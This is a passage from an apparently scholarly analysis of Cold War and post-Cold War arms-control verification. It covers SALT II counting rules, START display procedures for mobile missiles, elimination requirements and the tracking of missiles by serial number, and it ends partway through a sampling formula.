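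Neither standard could settle the dispute over the Backfire bomber, because the two governments disagreed about what the type as a whole could do. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a US Air Force colonel's study for the State Department's training institute, gives it an unrefuelled combat radius of more than 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres). This was too short for a return flight to most of the United States, but a Backfire might reach American targets on a one-way mission or with refuelling. American intelligence credited the bomber with some marginal intercontinental capability but expected it to operate mainly around the Soviet periphery. It also found that the Soviet Union had divided its Backfires about equally between its long-range air force and its navy.

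Counting Backfires would have forced the Soviet Union to scrap one weapon for each Backfire, in addition to those it already had to remove. In early 1975 an American working group in Geneva tried to define a heavy bomber. By May the argument had become so bitter that the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, told his delegation to stop trying. Aerial refuelling was central to the Backfire's range, but American officials also avoided discussing it because the United States depended heavily on tankers and wanted to keep them out of the treaty.

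The Backfire bomber's probe for in-flight refuelling was a visible feature, but removing it would not have changed the aircraft's basic range, and a workshop could presumably have put it back. So the two sides settled for Brezhnev's written promise that the Soviet Union would not extend the bomber's radius far enough to strike the United States, including by refuelling, and would not increase production (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

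Analysts could check parts of this promise by using satellites to watch the factory and look for Backfires training with tankers, but they could not readily see a change to the engines or fuel load. At the agreed maximum of 30 aircraft a year, the Soviet Union could also have added about 195 Backfires by the end of 1985, when SALT II was due to expire, without any of them counting toward the treaty's limits. Croker quotes a congressional panel that called assurances limiting the bomber only in peacetime "wholly irrelevant if not patently ridiculous". The panel was right that the promise did not remove the capability, but its verdict is too harsh, because peacetime limits on training and production affect what an air force can do in war. Croker, who supported the treaty, thought the promise a poor precedent for later bombers.

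### One test counts for the whole type

Missiles with MIRVs posed a similar problem, and for a while American officials thought silos would solve it. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, explains that before the Vladivostok summit of November 1974 they had concluded that none of the new Soviet ICBMs would fit into existing silos without modifications that satellites could detect. If the Soviet Union deployed only versions with MIRVs, every modified silo would hold one. But the Soviet Union began by deploying a single-warhead version of the SS-18, its largest missile, so a modified silo no longer showed which version was inside.

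SALT II counted missiles and launchers by type, so an analyst had to identify the type of silo but did not have to find out what was inside. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs. If one launcher had ever held or fired a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, except those used only for testing or training.

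The rule required a concession from the Soviet Union that the United States did not have to match. The missile list in SALT II names four Soviet types that had flown with both single and multiple warheads: the SS-17, SS-18, SS-19 and the submarine-launched SS-N-18. It records no single-warhead tests for the three American types with MIRVs. The Soviet Union therefore had to count any single-warhead missiles of those four types as if they had MIRVs.

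At the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk missile fields, the parties went further and counted every launcher as one for missiles with MIRVs, based on location alone. The treaty gives no reason for this rule, but the parties probably adopted it because the silos looked too similar for American analysts to tell apart reliably. Even if a silo there held a single-warhead missile, it counted toward the 820 land-based launchers of missiles with MIRVs that the treaty allowed the Soviet Union.

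The parties agreed that if either side built, converted or significantly altered a launcher after the treaty took effect, the launcher's external design had to show whether it was for missiles with MIRVs. The same rule applied to submarines. Work already under way was exempt, so silos that the Soviet Union was already rebuilding could have continued to look alike.

SALT II banned the SS-16 altogether. According to the American government's account of the treaty, the United States sought the ban so that analysts would not have to distinguish the missile from the shorter-range SS-20. A type rule would have counted every SS-20 as an ICBM, which the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The ban also covered production of the SS-16's third stage, its re-entry vehicle and the device that aimed it, so that the Soviet Union could not legally keep the parts for turning an SS-20 into an SS-16. But those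 parts were small enough to fit in a shed, and Huisken reports the objection that the Soviet Union could make the third stages in secret and convert the missiles within hours, too late for detection to help.

### The missile whose outside says little

Cruise missiles were even harder to tell apart. In an introductory note to Huisken's study, the series editor, Robert O'Neill, wrote that observers cannot reliably determine a missile's range or type of warhead from its exterior, its test flights or the vehicle carrying it. In January 1976 the United States proposed maximum ranges of 300 miles for cruise missiles launched from land, 1,200 for those launched from ships and submarines, and 1,500 for those launched from aircraft. At the time it seemed quite possible that all three would look identical even from close up, so an analyst might not have been able to tell from a photograph which limit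 applied.

SALT II classified cruise missiles as long-range by type. If a cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as long-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt only if its external design distinguished it from the long-range ones. The treaty defined range as the distance a missile could fly before running out of fuel, so a short test flight, which might have been made with a half-full tank, did not establish that a missile was short-range.

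A change of fuel could also alter a missile's range. Boeing's air-launched missile first flew on an ordinary jet fuel, and the Air Force later adopted denser fuels that held about 20 per cent more energy in the same volume, according to Air University. If range rose in proportion, the same switch would extend a missile's range from 600 to 720 kilometres without changing its shape. An external difference could show that two missiles were separate models, but not how far either would fly.

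The United States also made a concession over warheads. In 1977 it proposed that, once a temporary protocol had expired, conventionally armed cruise missiles on aircraft other than heavy bombers should be left out of the quota. It later dropped the idea because the Soviet Union might put nuclear missiles on Backfires and call them conventional. In December 1978 the United States accepted that any aircraft with long-range cruise missiles should count, whatever their warheads. This limited a conventional weapon that the Pentagon wanted to keep unrestricted, but it meant analysts would not have to tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones, which they could not do from outside.

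Soviet negotiators also worried that a government could build an unarmed drone for reconnaissance and later fit it with a warhead. SALT II required drones to look different from cruise missiles and banned converting either into the other.

Counting the aircraft that carried the missiles was easier, as long as satellites could tell them from airliners. The US Air Force studied the Boeing 747 as a carrier and estimated it could hold 48 to 90 cruise missiles. American negotiators suggested minor modifications that would let satellites distinguish such aircraft from civilian ones. Soviet negotiators also wanted a large carrier to count as more than one bomber. The final treaty banned both sides from converting non-bomber aircraft into carriers, except for a few for testing. It also capped existing types of heavy bomber at 20 long-range cruise missiles each and the average across all carriers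 at 28, so a new aircraft with 36 could balance a B-52 with 20.

This shortcut didn't work for ships and submarines, because navies already had many of them and any one might carry cruise missiles. The protocol to SALT II banned deployment of sea-launched and ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, but only until the end of 1981. Huisken thought verification was unlikely to get easier after that, because the US Navy wanted a conventional anti-ship missile and the Pentagon wanted a long-range nuclear one, and the two might look the same.

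### Exhibitions under START

START replaced SALT II's two standards with the single term "distinguishable". Two weapons were distinguishable if their functional and external differences, taken together, were observable by national technical means. Where satellite observation might be inconclusive, differences that inspectors could see on a visit also qualified. This made the rule more practical, since features on the underside of an aircraft or inside a weapons bay could now count, but two weapons could also qualify as distinguishable even if satellites alone could not tell them apart.

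Telling bombers apart mattered more under START than under SALT II because START counted warheads. Most American cruise-missile bombers counted as ten warheads each, while a nuclear bomber without such missiles counted as one. Misclassifying one aircraft could therefore leave nine warheads out of the total. START also excluded long-range cruise missiles with conventional warheads from the nuclear count if they were distinguishable from nuclear ones, which reopened an option the United States had abandoned in 1978.

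Each country could choose its own distinguishing features. This let engineers pick a change that suited the aircraft, and neither government had to redesign its weapons to the other's specifications. But foreign analysts might not know which of many small differences mattered. START dealt with this through distinguishability exhibitions, where the owner showed the other side's inspectors how versions of its bombers and cruise missiles differed. Analysts could then look for the same features in satellite photographs of other aircraft. The exhibitions were closer to inspections than to cooperative measures in the strict sense, but they made later satellite observation more useful.

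Displaying one aircraft could not guarantee that the rest of the fleet matched it. Inspectors who saw one conventional B-52 learned what the others were supposed to look like, but they still needed photographs or visits to check them. Features that a workshop could reverse needed repeated checks.

### When inspectors disagreed about a conversion

This problem returned under New START and was more acute. To meet the treaty's limits by February 2018, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its fourteen Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use. It declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit. Russia objected that it could not confirm that the tubes could no longer launch missiles or that the bombers could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. If the converted tubes and bombers still counted, the United States was 97 over the limit.

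The American government said its conversions met the treaty's requirements, and the dispute was still unresolved when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellites were of little help, because a disabled tube has the same kind of hatch as a working one and a conventional B-52H looks much like a nuclear one from above. Russian inspectors could see the changes but doubted that they were permanent. The two governments were now arguing about how much work it would take to undo the changes, rather than whether they were visible, and had no agreed way to measure that work.

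Destroying the tubes or bombers would have answered the objection, but the United States wanted the B-52Hs for conventional missions, and the submarines still needed their other twenty tubes. Russia also had a motive to press the complaint, because any extra launchers it could attribute to the United States strengthened its bargaining position, but that does not make the technical objection wrong. A treaty that accepts reversible conversions has to specify in advance how difficult reversal must be and how the other side can check.

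### When counting everything is cheaper

By a rough estimate, the strakelets on the B-52G were a bargain for a country that wanted to keep both versions of the bomber. Strakelets for 105 aircraft at $0.5 million each would have cost about $52 million. They kept the other 67 B-52Gs out of the smaller SALT II quota, at just under $0.8 million per place. Without the strakelets, the United States might have had to give up as many as 67 launchers for missiles with MIRVs once it reached the limit.

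Adding an external feature to mark which B-52Hs carried cruise missiles would have wasted money, because the Air Force intended to make every B-52H a cruise missile carrier. A counting rule does not overcount when every weapon of a type has the capability the rule assumes. It is also the better choice when the difference lies in a warhead or fuel tank that no affordable external feature would reveal.

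The drawback of a counting rule is that it gives no credit for restraint. An SS-18 with one warhead counted the same toward the SALT II quota as an SS-18 with ten, so the Soviet Union gained nothing under the treaty by deploying the less capable version and had a reason to deploy the ten-warhead version instead.

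## How did opening a roof on request make mobile missiles countable?

In September 1979 President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Crews would move each missile among its own 23 shelters so that Soviet planners could not tell which one to attack. The same secrecy would have kept Soviet analysts from counting the missiles, since 23 closed shelters could hold one missile or several. So the designers put openings in the shelter roofs. Crews would uncover a whole group of shelters, give Soviet satellites time to photograph one missile and 22 empty shelters, then close the openings and move the missile again.

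All the shelters would have had to be uncovered, because a second missile could have been in any that stayed closed. That would also have revealed the missile's position until crews moved it. President Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981, but every later display of mobile missiles involved the same trade-off, because letting the other side count the missiles also helped it aim at them.

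In the 1970s, American crews strengthening Minuteman silos put up temporary covers to keep the weather off their work. Soviet members of the Standing Consultative Commission complained that the covers were deliberate concealment, which SALT I banned. The United States denied this, but in 1977 it cut the size of the covers by nearly half. A ban on concealment invites such disputes because a cover that keeps out rain also blocks a satellite's view. If the other side has a right to see under a cover, it matters much less why the cover is there.

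### The first displays, at SS-25 bases

The INF Treaty of 1987 created a right to have roofs opened on request. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s but let it keep the SS-25, a road-mobile ICBM with one warhead. The two missiles travelled on similar heavy trucks, so the Soviet Union could easily have hidden a few SS-20s at an SS-25 base. The Congressional Research Service says the treaty's displays were meant to deter either side from deploying banned missiles at bases for permitted ones.

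Under Article XII of the INF Treaty, either government could request a display at one of the other's bases for road-mobile ICBMs. Within six hours, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages there and drive every launcher, with its missile, completely outside. The launchers had to stay in view until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. The right did not cover former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for other missiles, but inspectors could visit those. Only the Soviet Union had launchers to display, because the United States never deployed a mobile ICBM.

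The right to request an open roof was to last until a strategic arms treaty took effect, but for no more than three years after the INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. It lapsed in June 1991, and START did not take effect until December 1994, so for three and a half years neither treaty gave the United States this right.

The INF displays were mainly a way to check which type of missile was at a base. The treaty didn't limit SS-25s, so a base with ten of them where analysts expected nine would not have violated it. START later capped the warheads on mobile ICBMs at 1,100, so the number of missiles mattered too.

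### From a request to a photograph

START first restricted where mobile launchers could be based. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, these rules were necessary because mobility makes it hard to verify how many launchers a country has deployed. Each road-mobile launcher had to be based in a restricted area of at most five square kilometres, which could hold no more than ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. The restricted areas lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England, where launchers could travel for training and maintenance. Each deployment area could contain only one base for road-mobile ICBMs.

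Article XII of the START treaty sets out the display procedure. The requesting government named one or more restricted areas, which had to belong to the same base and together house no more than 10 per cent of the host's deployed road-mobile launchers. The host then had up to 12 hours to open the garage roofs and move each launcher either beside its garage or halfway out of it. It could not use any concealment, and everything had to stay in view until 18 hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to take pictures.

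| | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Display must begin within | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Display lasts until | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Guaranteed viewing time | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Requests per year | 6 | 7, shared with trains and bombers |
| Launchers on view | All those at one base | Those in the chosen areas, home to up to 10 per cent of the force |
| Position of launchers | Completely outside | Beside the garage or halfway out |

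The requesting side knew its own satellites' orbits, so it could time a request to make the six-hour display coincide with a satellite pass. Timing mattered because a satellite might cross a particular base in good light only once a day. Suppose a satellite was due over a base at 11:00 local time. A request sent at 20:00 the evening before required the launchers to be outside by 08:00 and to stay there until 14:00. Any request between 17:00 and 23:00 would have put the pass inside the guaranteed period.

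The roof rule also meant that the host had to build garages with roofs that could open, according to the US government's analysis. The Soviet Union probably had to change little, since SS-25 garages had sliding roofs anyway so that a crew could fire the missile from inside. With the roof open and the launcher halfway out, an analyst could see most of the launcher and whether anything stood behind it.

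### Trains and bombers

The seven yearly requests also had to cover missile trains and bombers, and each request could name only one of the three kinds of weapon. The Soviet Union's rail-mobile missile was the SS-24, which carried ten warheads. Its trains were based in rail garrisons. Each side could have at most seven garrisons, and each garrison could have no more train sheds than declared trains. On request, the host had to pull the whole train out of its shed and park it elsewhere in the garrison. One request could cover up to eight parking sites but no more than two in any garrison, so a request for all eight had to include at least four garrisons.

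Article XII contained a small drafting mistake. It required governments to identify parking sites by the designations listed in an annex to the data base. Late in the negotiations, the two sides had removed those designations when they moved all geographic coordinates into the confidential agreement, but nobody corrected the article. The US government called this an oversight in its analysis and said it would ask the treaty's joint commission to restore the designations.

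A request for a bomber display covered every heavy bomber at one air base. The host had to move the bombers out of their hangars, except any that were not readily movable because of maintenance or operations, and list the exceptions within 12 hours of the request. The list made the exception harder to abuse, because a bomber under repair at every display would have attracted attention. Bomber displays were the part of Article XII that affected the United States in practice.

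The public cannot tell how often either side used these rights or what the photographs contained. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) lists display requests and their cancellations among the messages that neither side could publish, but either side could normally publish notices about the destruction of a silo or bomber after three months. The same list includes requests to display a "special purpose submarine" and a reply for when the submarine is not in port, so governments extended the method to at least one weapon that Article XII did not mention.

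### Why the number of garages mattered

A display on its own can miss an undeclared launcher because the host has time to move it. Suppose a hypothetical base has four restricted areas, each declared as home to nine launchers, and the host secretly keeps a tenth in one of them. If the other side requests a display of three areas, including that one, the host has up to 12 hours to drive the extra launcher to the fourth, where the roofs will stay closed. If the fourth area has a spare garage, the satellite will photograph 27 launchers in the three open areas, matching the data base, and analysts will not detect the extra one.

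START dealt with this by limiting garage space. The garages in a restricted area could not have room for more launchers than were declared for it. Satellites could check this rule all year without a request, because a garage can be measured from above with its roof shut. If the fourth area has room for nine launchers and all nine are inside, the extra one has to be parked outside or hidden in the woods.

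Across the whole force, if a country declares 288 launchers and has 288 garage spaces, a 289th launcher always leaves at least one without a garage. A spare launcher can use an empty garage while another is away on exercise, but then the other one has to stay away. A crew must always be hiding a large vehicle somewhere, and finding cover, fuel and security for it in all weather.

The garage rule would have been much weaker without displays. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher on a forest road. If the garage roofs are shut, the host can say the launcher came from one of the garages, which is now empty. Opening the roofs and displaying nine launchers outside nine garages rules out that explanation for those garages. The host can still say the launcher came from another restricted area, because one request can cover only part of the force, but it has fewer areas to choose from.

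A display could not provide a complete count of the force because it covered only launchers inside the chosen restricted areas. Article XII did not require the host to account for launchers that were away. If seven launchers appeared at an area declared to have nine, the other two could legally be training elsewhere in the deployment area. The United States would not have been notified, since START required no notice of routine road movements within a deployment area. A shortfall was therefore weak evidence, but a tenth launcher would have been hard to explain.

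The garage rule also applied only inside restricted areas. A country could build an agricultural shed somewhere else and keep a launcher in it, and the other side could not ask for that roof to be opened, because requests could name only declared areas. But the launcher would be cut off from the base that supplied its crew and maintenance, and a satellite could photograph it on any trip between the two.

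### How much of the force could seven requests cover?

Seven requests a year, each covering up to 10 per cent of the road-mobile force, could reveal at most 70 per cent of it. Reaching that maximum assumed that the requesting side used no requests on trains or bombers and never asked to see the same area twice. Requests also had to name whole restricted areas, which usually left part of the 10 per cent unused.

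Suppose a hypothetical force has 288 launchers at eight bases, each with four restricted areas of nine launchers. One request can cover at most ten per cent of the force, or 28.8 launchers, which allows three areas with 27 launchers. Seven requests can therefore cover 189 launchers, about 66 per cent of the force. Because no base could receive more than two requests a year, the requesting side had to spread the seven over at least four bases.

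Read literally, Article XII's 10 per cent limit would have ruled out any request to a country with a small enough force. If the country had 80 launchers in areas of nine each, the limit would be eight launchers, fewer than a single area contained. The negotiators were thinking of a Soviet force with hundreds of launchers, for which the rule worked well enough.

For the force of 288, the chance of exposing one surplus launcher in a year can be estimated by multiplying three chances. The first is the chance that a display covers the right area. If the host keeps the launcher at one restricted area and the requesting side chooses 21 of the 32 areas at random each year, this is 21/32, or about 66 per cent. The other two are the chance that the satellite gets a usable picture and the chance that the launcher is still there when it passes.

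The cloudy cases in the table below assume 60 per cent of pictures fail. The table also includes a host that manages to drive the launcher away nine times out of ten. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions, and the five-year figures assume each year is independent.

| Assumption | Chance of exposure in one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher stays; every picture is usable | 66% | over 99% |
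| Launcher stays; cloud spoils 60% of pictures | 26% | 78% |
| Host removes it nine times in ten; every picture is usable | 7% | 29% |
| Host removes it nine times in ten; cloud spoils 60% of pictures | 3% | 12% |

The result depends far more on whether the host can move the launcher in time than on the number of requests. Doubling the quota to fourteen would at most double the one-year figure in the last row, but the figure would be about five times as high if the host failed to move the launcher in time for half of the requests.

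One extra launcher would have made little military difference, however, and the chance of detection rises with the number hidden. If the host hid five surplus launchers at five different areas, the pictures were usable and each launcher had the same nine-in-ten chance of being moved successfully, the chance of exposing at least one in a year would be about 29 per cent. After some requests, the host would also have to move several launchers at once, which is harder to do unnoticed than the calculation assumes.

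### Twelve hours to drive away

The most serious objection to displays is that the host gets a warning. A circular deployment area of 125,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 200 kilometres. At an average of 20 kilometres an hour, a launcher near the centre could reach the edge in ten hours, two hours before the deadline. Article XII does not require launchers to stay where they are once a request arrives, and they may legally travel by road within their deployment area.

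START's ban on concealment was of limited help in counting mobile missiles, because it exempted cover and concealment practices at ICBM bases and in deployment areas. It allowed these because road-mobile missiles survive by being hard to find. A crew could park under trees or a camouflage net without breaking the treaty. An extra launcher would be illegal, but hidden in the forest it would look the same as a hidden declared one.

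The parties could have given the host less notice, as in the INF Treaty, which allowed only six hours. START allowed twelve. The treaty text contains no explanation for this, but the longer notice disrupted military routine less, and by then the United States had other ways to look for surplus missiles. START let inspectors visit bases, where they could check far more than a satellite could, and every mobile missile had a serial number that they could compare with the data base. With those checks in place, a display did not have to catch a launcher by surprise. It served mainly to confirm, at low cost and without a visit, that the launchers at their bases matched the list.

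A side that had chosen a facility for inspection could not request a display there until the inspectors had left, and a side that had requested a display had to wait until it ended before choosing that facility for inspection. This spared the host from lining up launchers and escorting inspectors on the same day. But it also ruled out an effective combination, in which inspectors kept a base's launchers in place while satellites searched the surrounding country.

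Cloud was a simpler problem, but the treaty did less about it. If events beyond the host's control prevented a display, the host could cancel it, and the request did not count against the quota. But if the display went ahead under thick cloud, the requesting side wasted one of its seven requests. It could reduce this risk by checking the forecast first, since it needed to predict the weather only 12 to 18 hours ahead. By the end of the 1980s the United States also had a radar satellite, which could make images through cloud and at night, though in less detail than a good photograph.

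### Launchers in the open during a crisis

Parking missile launchers in plain view for six hours also made them easier to destroy. The added danger was limited because the other side already had the coordinates of the garages, and an ordinary garage gives little protection from a nuclear weapon. The main loss for the host was that it could not send those launchers into the forest during the display. This loss was small because each request could cover at most 10 per cent of the road-mobile force.

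The ceiling applied to each request, though, and Article XII of START did not prohibit several requests at once, whereas the INF Treaty allowed only one base at a time to be on display. A government that received seven START requests on the same day would have had to keep up to 70 per cent of its road-mobile launchers in place at the same time, and might well have suspected an attack.

It could then have refused legally, because Article XIV let either side declare an operational dispersal, sending its missiles, submarines and bombers out of their bases to protect them. During a dispersal, that side could suspend displays, inspections and almost all notifications. The treaty did not limit how often or for how long a government could do this. It still had to announce missile test flights, since an unannounced launch in a crisis might look like the start of a war. Foreign monitors could also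 stay at the gates of missile factories.

This removed the display when an accurate count arguably mattered most, but a government that feared an attack would probably have refused to line up its launchers whatever the treaty required. Without Article XIV, refusing would have violated the treaty in the middle of a crisis. The article made refusal lawful and set out how the two sides would return to normal afterwards.

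Several provisions made the suspension less attractive as a way to cheat. In an agreed statement, the two governments promised to use operational dispersals only in a crisis, for reasons of national security, and said they expected them to be rare. If one side suspended the provisions, the other could do the same without dispersing its own forces. A display interrupted by a suspension did not count against the quota. Displays and inspections could resume four days after the dispersing side announced that the dispersal was over, and that side then had to supply all the information it had withheld.

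The other side also had 30 days to request two extra displays, at mobile missile bases or air bases, outside the yearly quota. According to the US government's analysis, these were also exempt from the limit of two requests per base. If both were used for road-mobile launchers, they could cover at most 20 per cent of the force. This was a modest check after a period when a government could have moved its launchers without reporting it, but falsely declaring a crisis would have alarmed the other side and drawn attention to the bases involved.

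Peacetime exercises had tighter rules. An exercise dispersal of mobile missiles could last no more than 30 days, and each side could hold no more than two in any two calendar years. During a dispersal, the other side could not request displays at the participating bases. A base could therefore be closed to displays for about 60 days in two years, or 8 per cent of the time. After a dispersal, inspectors could visit up to 40 per cent of the bases involved to confirm that no more launchers were based there than the data base listed. For large bomber exercises, which the two sides announced once a year, the other side could request one extra display at a participating air base as soon as it heard that the exercise was over, but it had to wait three days for inspections.

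### Destroying weapons where satellites could see

The parties also used displays at the end of a weapon's life, and these did not require a request. *START I*, the conversion and elimination part of the US government's analysis, describes what the owner had to destroy and how long the remains had to stay in view. The rules depended on how easily a weapon could be rebuilt or swapped for another.

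Eliminating a mobile launcher required inspectors. A crew had to destroy the mechanism that raised the missile and cut at least 78 centimetres off the vehicle's chassis, without reattaching the piece later. Negotiators banned reattachment because the Soviet Union had welded the removed sections back onto some vehicles after eliminating SS-23 launchers under the INF Treaty. The owner could keep using a shortened truck for other work, which the Soviet side wanted for economic reasons. For a rail launcher, the crew had to cut the railcar in half.

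Both inspectors and satellites could monitor the elimination of bombers. The owner cut off the tail and wings and severed the fuselage, finishing within 60 days. The remains then had to lie in the open for 90 days unless inspectors saw them sooner. Inspectors could also check a cruise-missile bomber before the cutting started, because eliminating each one took eight or ten warheads off its owner's total and an analyst needed to know that it was the declared kind of aircraft. Satellites could follow the rest of the work.

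Submarines stayed visible while shipyards removed their missile tubes. The yard could remove the whole missile section or cut out the tubes along with the parts of the hull they passed through. If it cut out only the tubes and those parts of the hull, the submarine had to remain in view for ten more days after notice that the work was complete. Without those ten days, the yard could have left the supporting ribs in place or begun rebuilding the compartment before anyone had a clear view of it.

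Garages for mobile launchers had to be eliminated in a similar way. Workers had to remove the building and destroy its foundation, then leave the broken foundation visible for 90 days or until an inspection. This protected the garage rule, because a photograph of the broken foundation confirmed that the host had lost the covered space.

Eliminating a silo required no inspectors. The owner gave 30 days' notice and moved missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away so that their presence would not confuse analysts. Crews had to finish the work within 180 days of opening or removing the silo door. They removed or destroyed the door and either excavated the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blew it up to a depth of at least six. Until they had done this, the silo still counted as containing a missile.

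The hole then had to stay visible for another 90 days. Crews could smooth its sides for safety but could not fill it with earth. Cloud could easily ruin a six-hour display but was much less of a problem over three months. Even if a satellite passed only once every ten days and cloud spoiled 60 per cent of its pictures, the chance that all nine passes would fail was about 1 per cent (0.6^9).

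## How did serial numbers and movement notices track missiles that satellites lost sight of?

Unlike a silo, a mobile missile can move between launchers, trains and storage buildings. Missiles of one type look alike from above, and Soviet mobile missiles travelled in canisters, closed tubes from which crews also launched them. If satellite images show a canister at one base in March and a canister at another in June, an analyst cannot tell whether the country has two missiles or has moved one.

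Inspectors who only count missiles have the same difficulty. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, imagined a team that finds 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The three sites might hold 120 missiles, or the country might have only 50 and keep moving them. Inspecting every site on the same day would settle the total, but it would take many inspectors and show an attacker where all the missiles were.

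Fetter and Garwin proposed attaching a tag to each permitted missile, which would turn a limit on missiles into a ban on untagged ones. If a treaty allows 300 missiles, the parties make 300 tags. Any missile without a valid tag is then a violation, and nobody has to find and count the other 300 to prove it.

### A factory number in place of a tag

START adopted a simpler version of this idea. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number of letters and digits that the owner applies with its own technology. Only mobile ICBMs needed one. These included the Soviet SS-24 and SS-25 and the American MX, by then called Peacekeeper, which stood in silos but counted as mobile for this purpose under the treaty.

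Missiles that already existed when the two governments signed START needed a number only on the canister. Soviet negotiators said they were not certain of the numbers on the first stages inside, and that opening every canister to check was too great a burden. Missiles that left the factory after signature needed a number on both the canister and the first stage, and the owner had to report which stage was in which canister.

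A crew could take an older missile out of its canister and put in a different one without changing the number on the outside. Pairing the canister's number with the one on the missile's first stage made a swap riskier. But inspectors could read the first-stage number only if it was visible without opening the canister or if workers had taken the missile out to destroy it, so a swap might go unnoticed for years.

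The host's escort chose the spot from which inspectors read a serial number, but it had to allow an accurate reading. If part of the launcher hid the number, the owner had to copy it somewhere visible.

### The tags that START did without

The United States had hoped to use tags that were much harder to forge than serial numbers. Fuller (2006) reports in *US START TID Development Program* that it spent about $30 million over six years on tags for missile motors. Fuller, who managed part of the work for the Department of Energy, recalls that the scientists assumed an opponent with an unlimited budget and full knowledge of how each tag worked. Typically, one national laboratory developed a tag and another tried to defeat it.

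*Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dressel and McCann, 1994), a contractor's report to the Defense Nuclear Agency, describes how the main candidates worked and how they did in testing.

| Tag | What made each one unique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective particle tag | Flakes of a shiny mineral, scattered at random in clear plastic on the missile's surface | An improved version did better in a 1992 trial |
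| Ultrasonic tag | Echoes from irregularities in the missile's own composite casing | Too often failed to recognise the same spot twice |
| Fibre-optic seal | Light leaking between glass fibres in a looped cable | Faulty connectors prevented enough readings |
| Diode tag | A radio echo from a group of diodes | The echo changed with temperature |
| Electronic tag | A chip with an encrypted identity and a sensor for movement | The chip was designed but not yet in production |

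An inspector read the reflective particle tag by lighting it from 20 angles and photographing the reflections each time. A computer then compared the photographs with the original set. A forger would have had to place every flake at the right angle. Fuller says scientists at the Livermore laboratory still managed to defeat the first version, secretly, for the military's Joint Staff in 1988 or 1989. American negotiators were demonstrating the tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989.

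A tag that failed to identify its own missile would also have been a serious problem, because an honest owner would then be accused of cheating. Fuller remembers the ultrasonic tag as one of two finalists that the Defense Department made ready for use, but Hill and colleagues report that its developers recommended shelving it after tests and that the agency never turned it into a field system. Their account is probably more reliable on this point because they took part in the testing and wrote soon afterwards.

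START's negotiators accepted what Fuller calls "host supplied, host applied" numbers. He was not told why, but he thinks one or both governments may have found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or Washington may simply have wanted to finish the treaty. The tags may also have come too late, since he dates the approval of the two finalists to 1991–92 and the presidents signed START in July 1991. A factory number needed no foreign material on the missile and no special reader, but a workshop could easily copy it.

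### From the factory gate to the scrapyard

The serial numbers were useful mainly because the owner had to report them when it moved a missile. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* sets the deadlines for these reports.

| Event | Deadline for the notice | Serial number included? |
|---|---|---|
| START takes effect | Within 30 days | Yes, for every mobile missile |
| A missile not on a launcher travels between facilities | Within 48 hours of the end of the journey | Yes |
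| A launcher and its missile leave for a new base | At least 24 hours before | No |
| They arrive | Within 48 hours | Yes |
| A missile train leaves its garrison on a routine trip | At least 24 hours before | No |
| An exercise dispersal begins | Within 18 hours | No |
| An exercise dispersal ends | Within 8 hours | No |
| The owner test-fires a missile's motor on the ground | Within 5 days | Yes |
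| The owner plans to destroy a missile | At least 30 days before | Yes |

Suppose workers at the Votkinsk factory in Russia finish missile number 2208 in March 1996. Before it leaves, a Russian escort gives its number to American monitors at the gate, who can also read it on the canister. If the missile reaches a base on 20 March, Russia has to report the journey by 22 March, giving the missile's number, the places of departure and arrival, the dates and the means of transport. When soldiers load the missile onto a launcher, Russia has the usual five days to report the change.

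In June 2001 Russia moves the launcher to another base. American analysts learn at least 24 hours ahead how many launchers will leave, where they will leave from and where they are going, so they can arrange for satellites to watch the route. A second notice, sent after the launcher has arrived, gives the serial number, 2208. It also lists where the launcher was at least once every four days during any part of the road journey outside the deployment area. These positions arrive too late to help anyone attack the launcher on the road, but analysts can compare them with photographs they already have, and Russia doesn't know which photographs those are.

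In 2007 Russia announces that it will destroy missile 2208. According to *START I*, it can do this only at a facility on an agreed list, where inspectors may watch. Once the missile is out of its canister, they can compare the number on the first stage with the one Russia reported eleven years earlier. If Russia instead used up the motor in a ground test, it would have to report that too. If workers cut the motor up for testing, Russia would have to send a separate notice for each segment they removed, giving the length of what remained.

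At any point in these eleven years, the list should show one location for missile 2208. If inspectors find that number somewhere else, or find a number that is not on the list, Russia has to explain it. A satellite cannot read the number, but if it photographs a launcher far outside its deployment area on a day when Russia reported no relocation, the United States can ask which missile it was.

Exercise dispersals interrupted this record because the opening notice named only the bases involved. The closing notice had to state how many launchers had not returned to each restricted area. If the host would not take inspectors to a missing road launcher, the notice also had to say where it was and why. Inspectors who visited a base after the exercise could read the serial numbers of the missiles there, so a crew that had brought back a different missile would have needed a matching number for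 it.

### What a sample of readings can find

Inspectors did not have to read every number. Suppose N missiles are at declared sites, k of them are missing from the list, and inspectors read n numbers at random. Their chance of finding at least one unlisted missile is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

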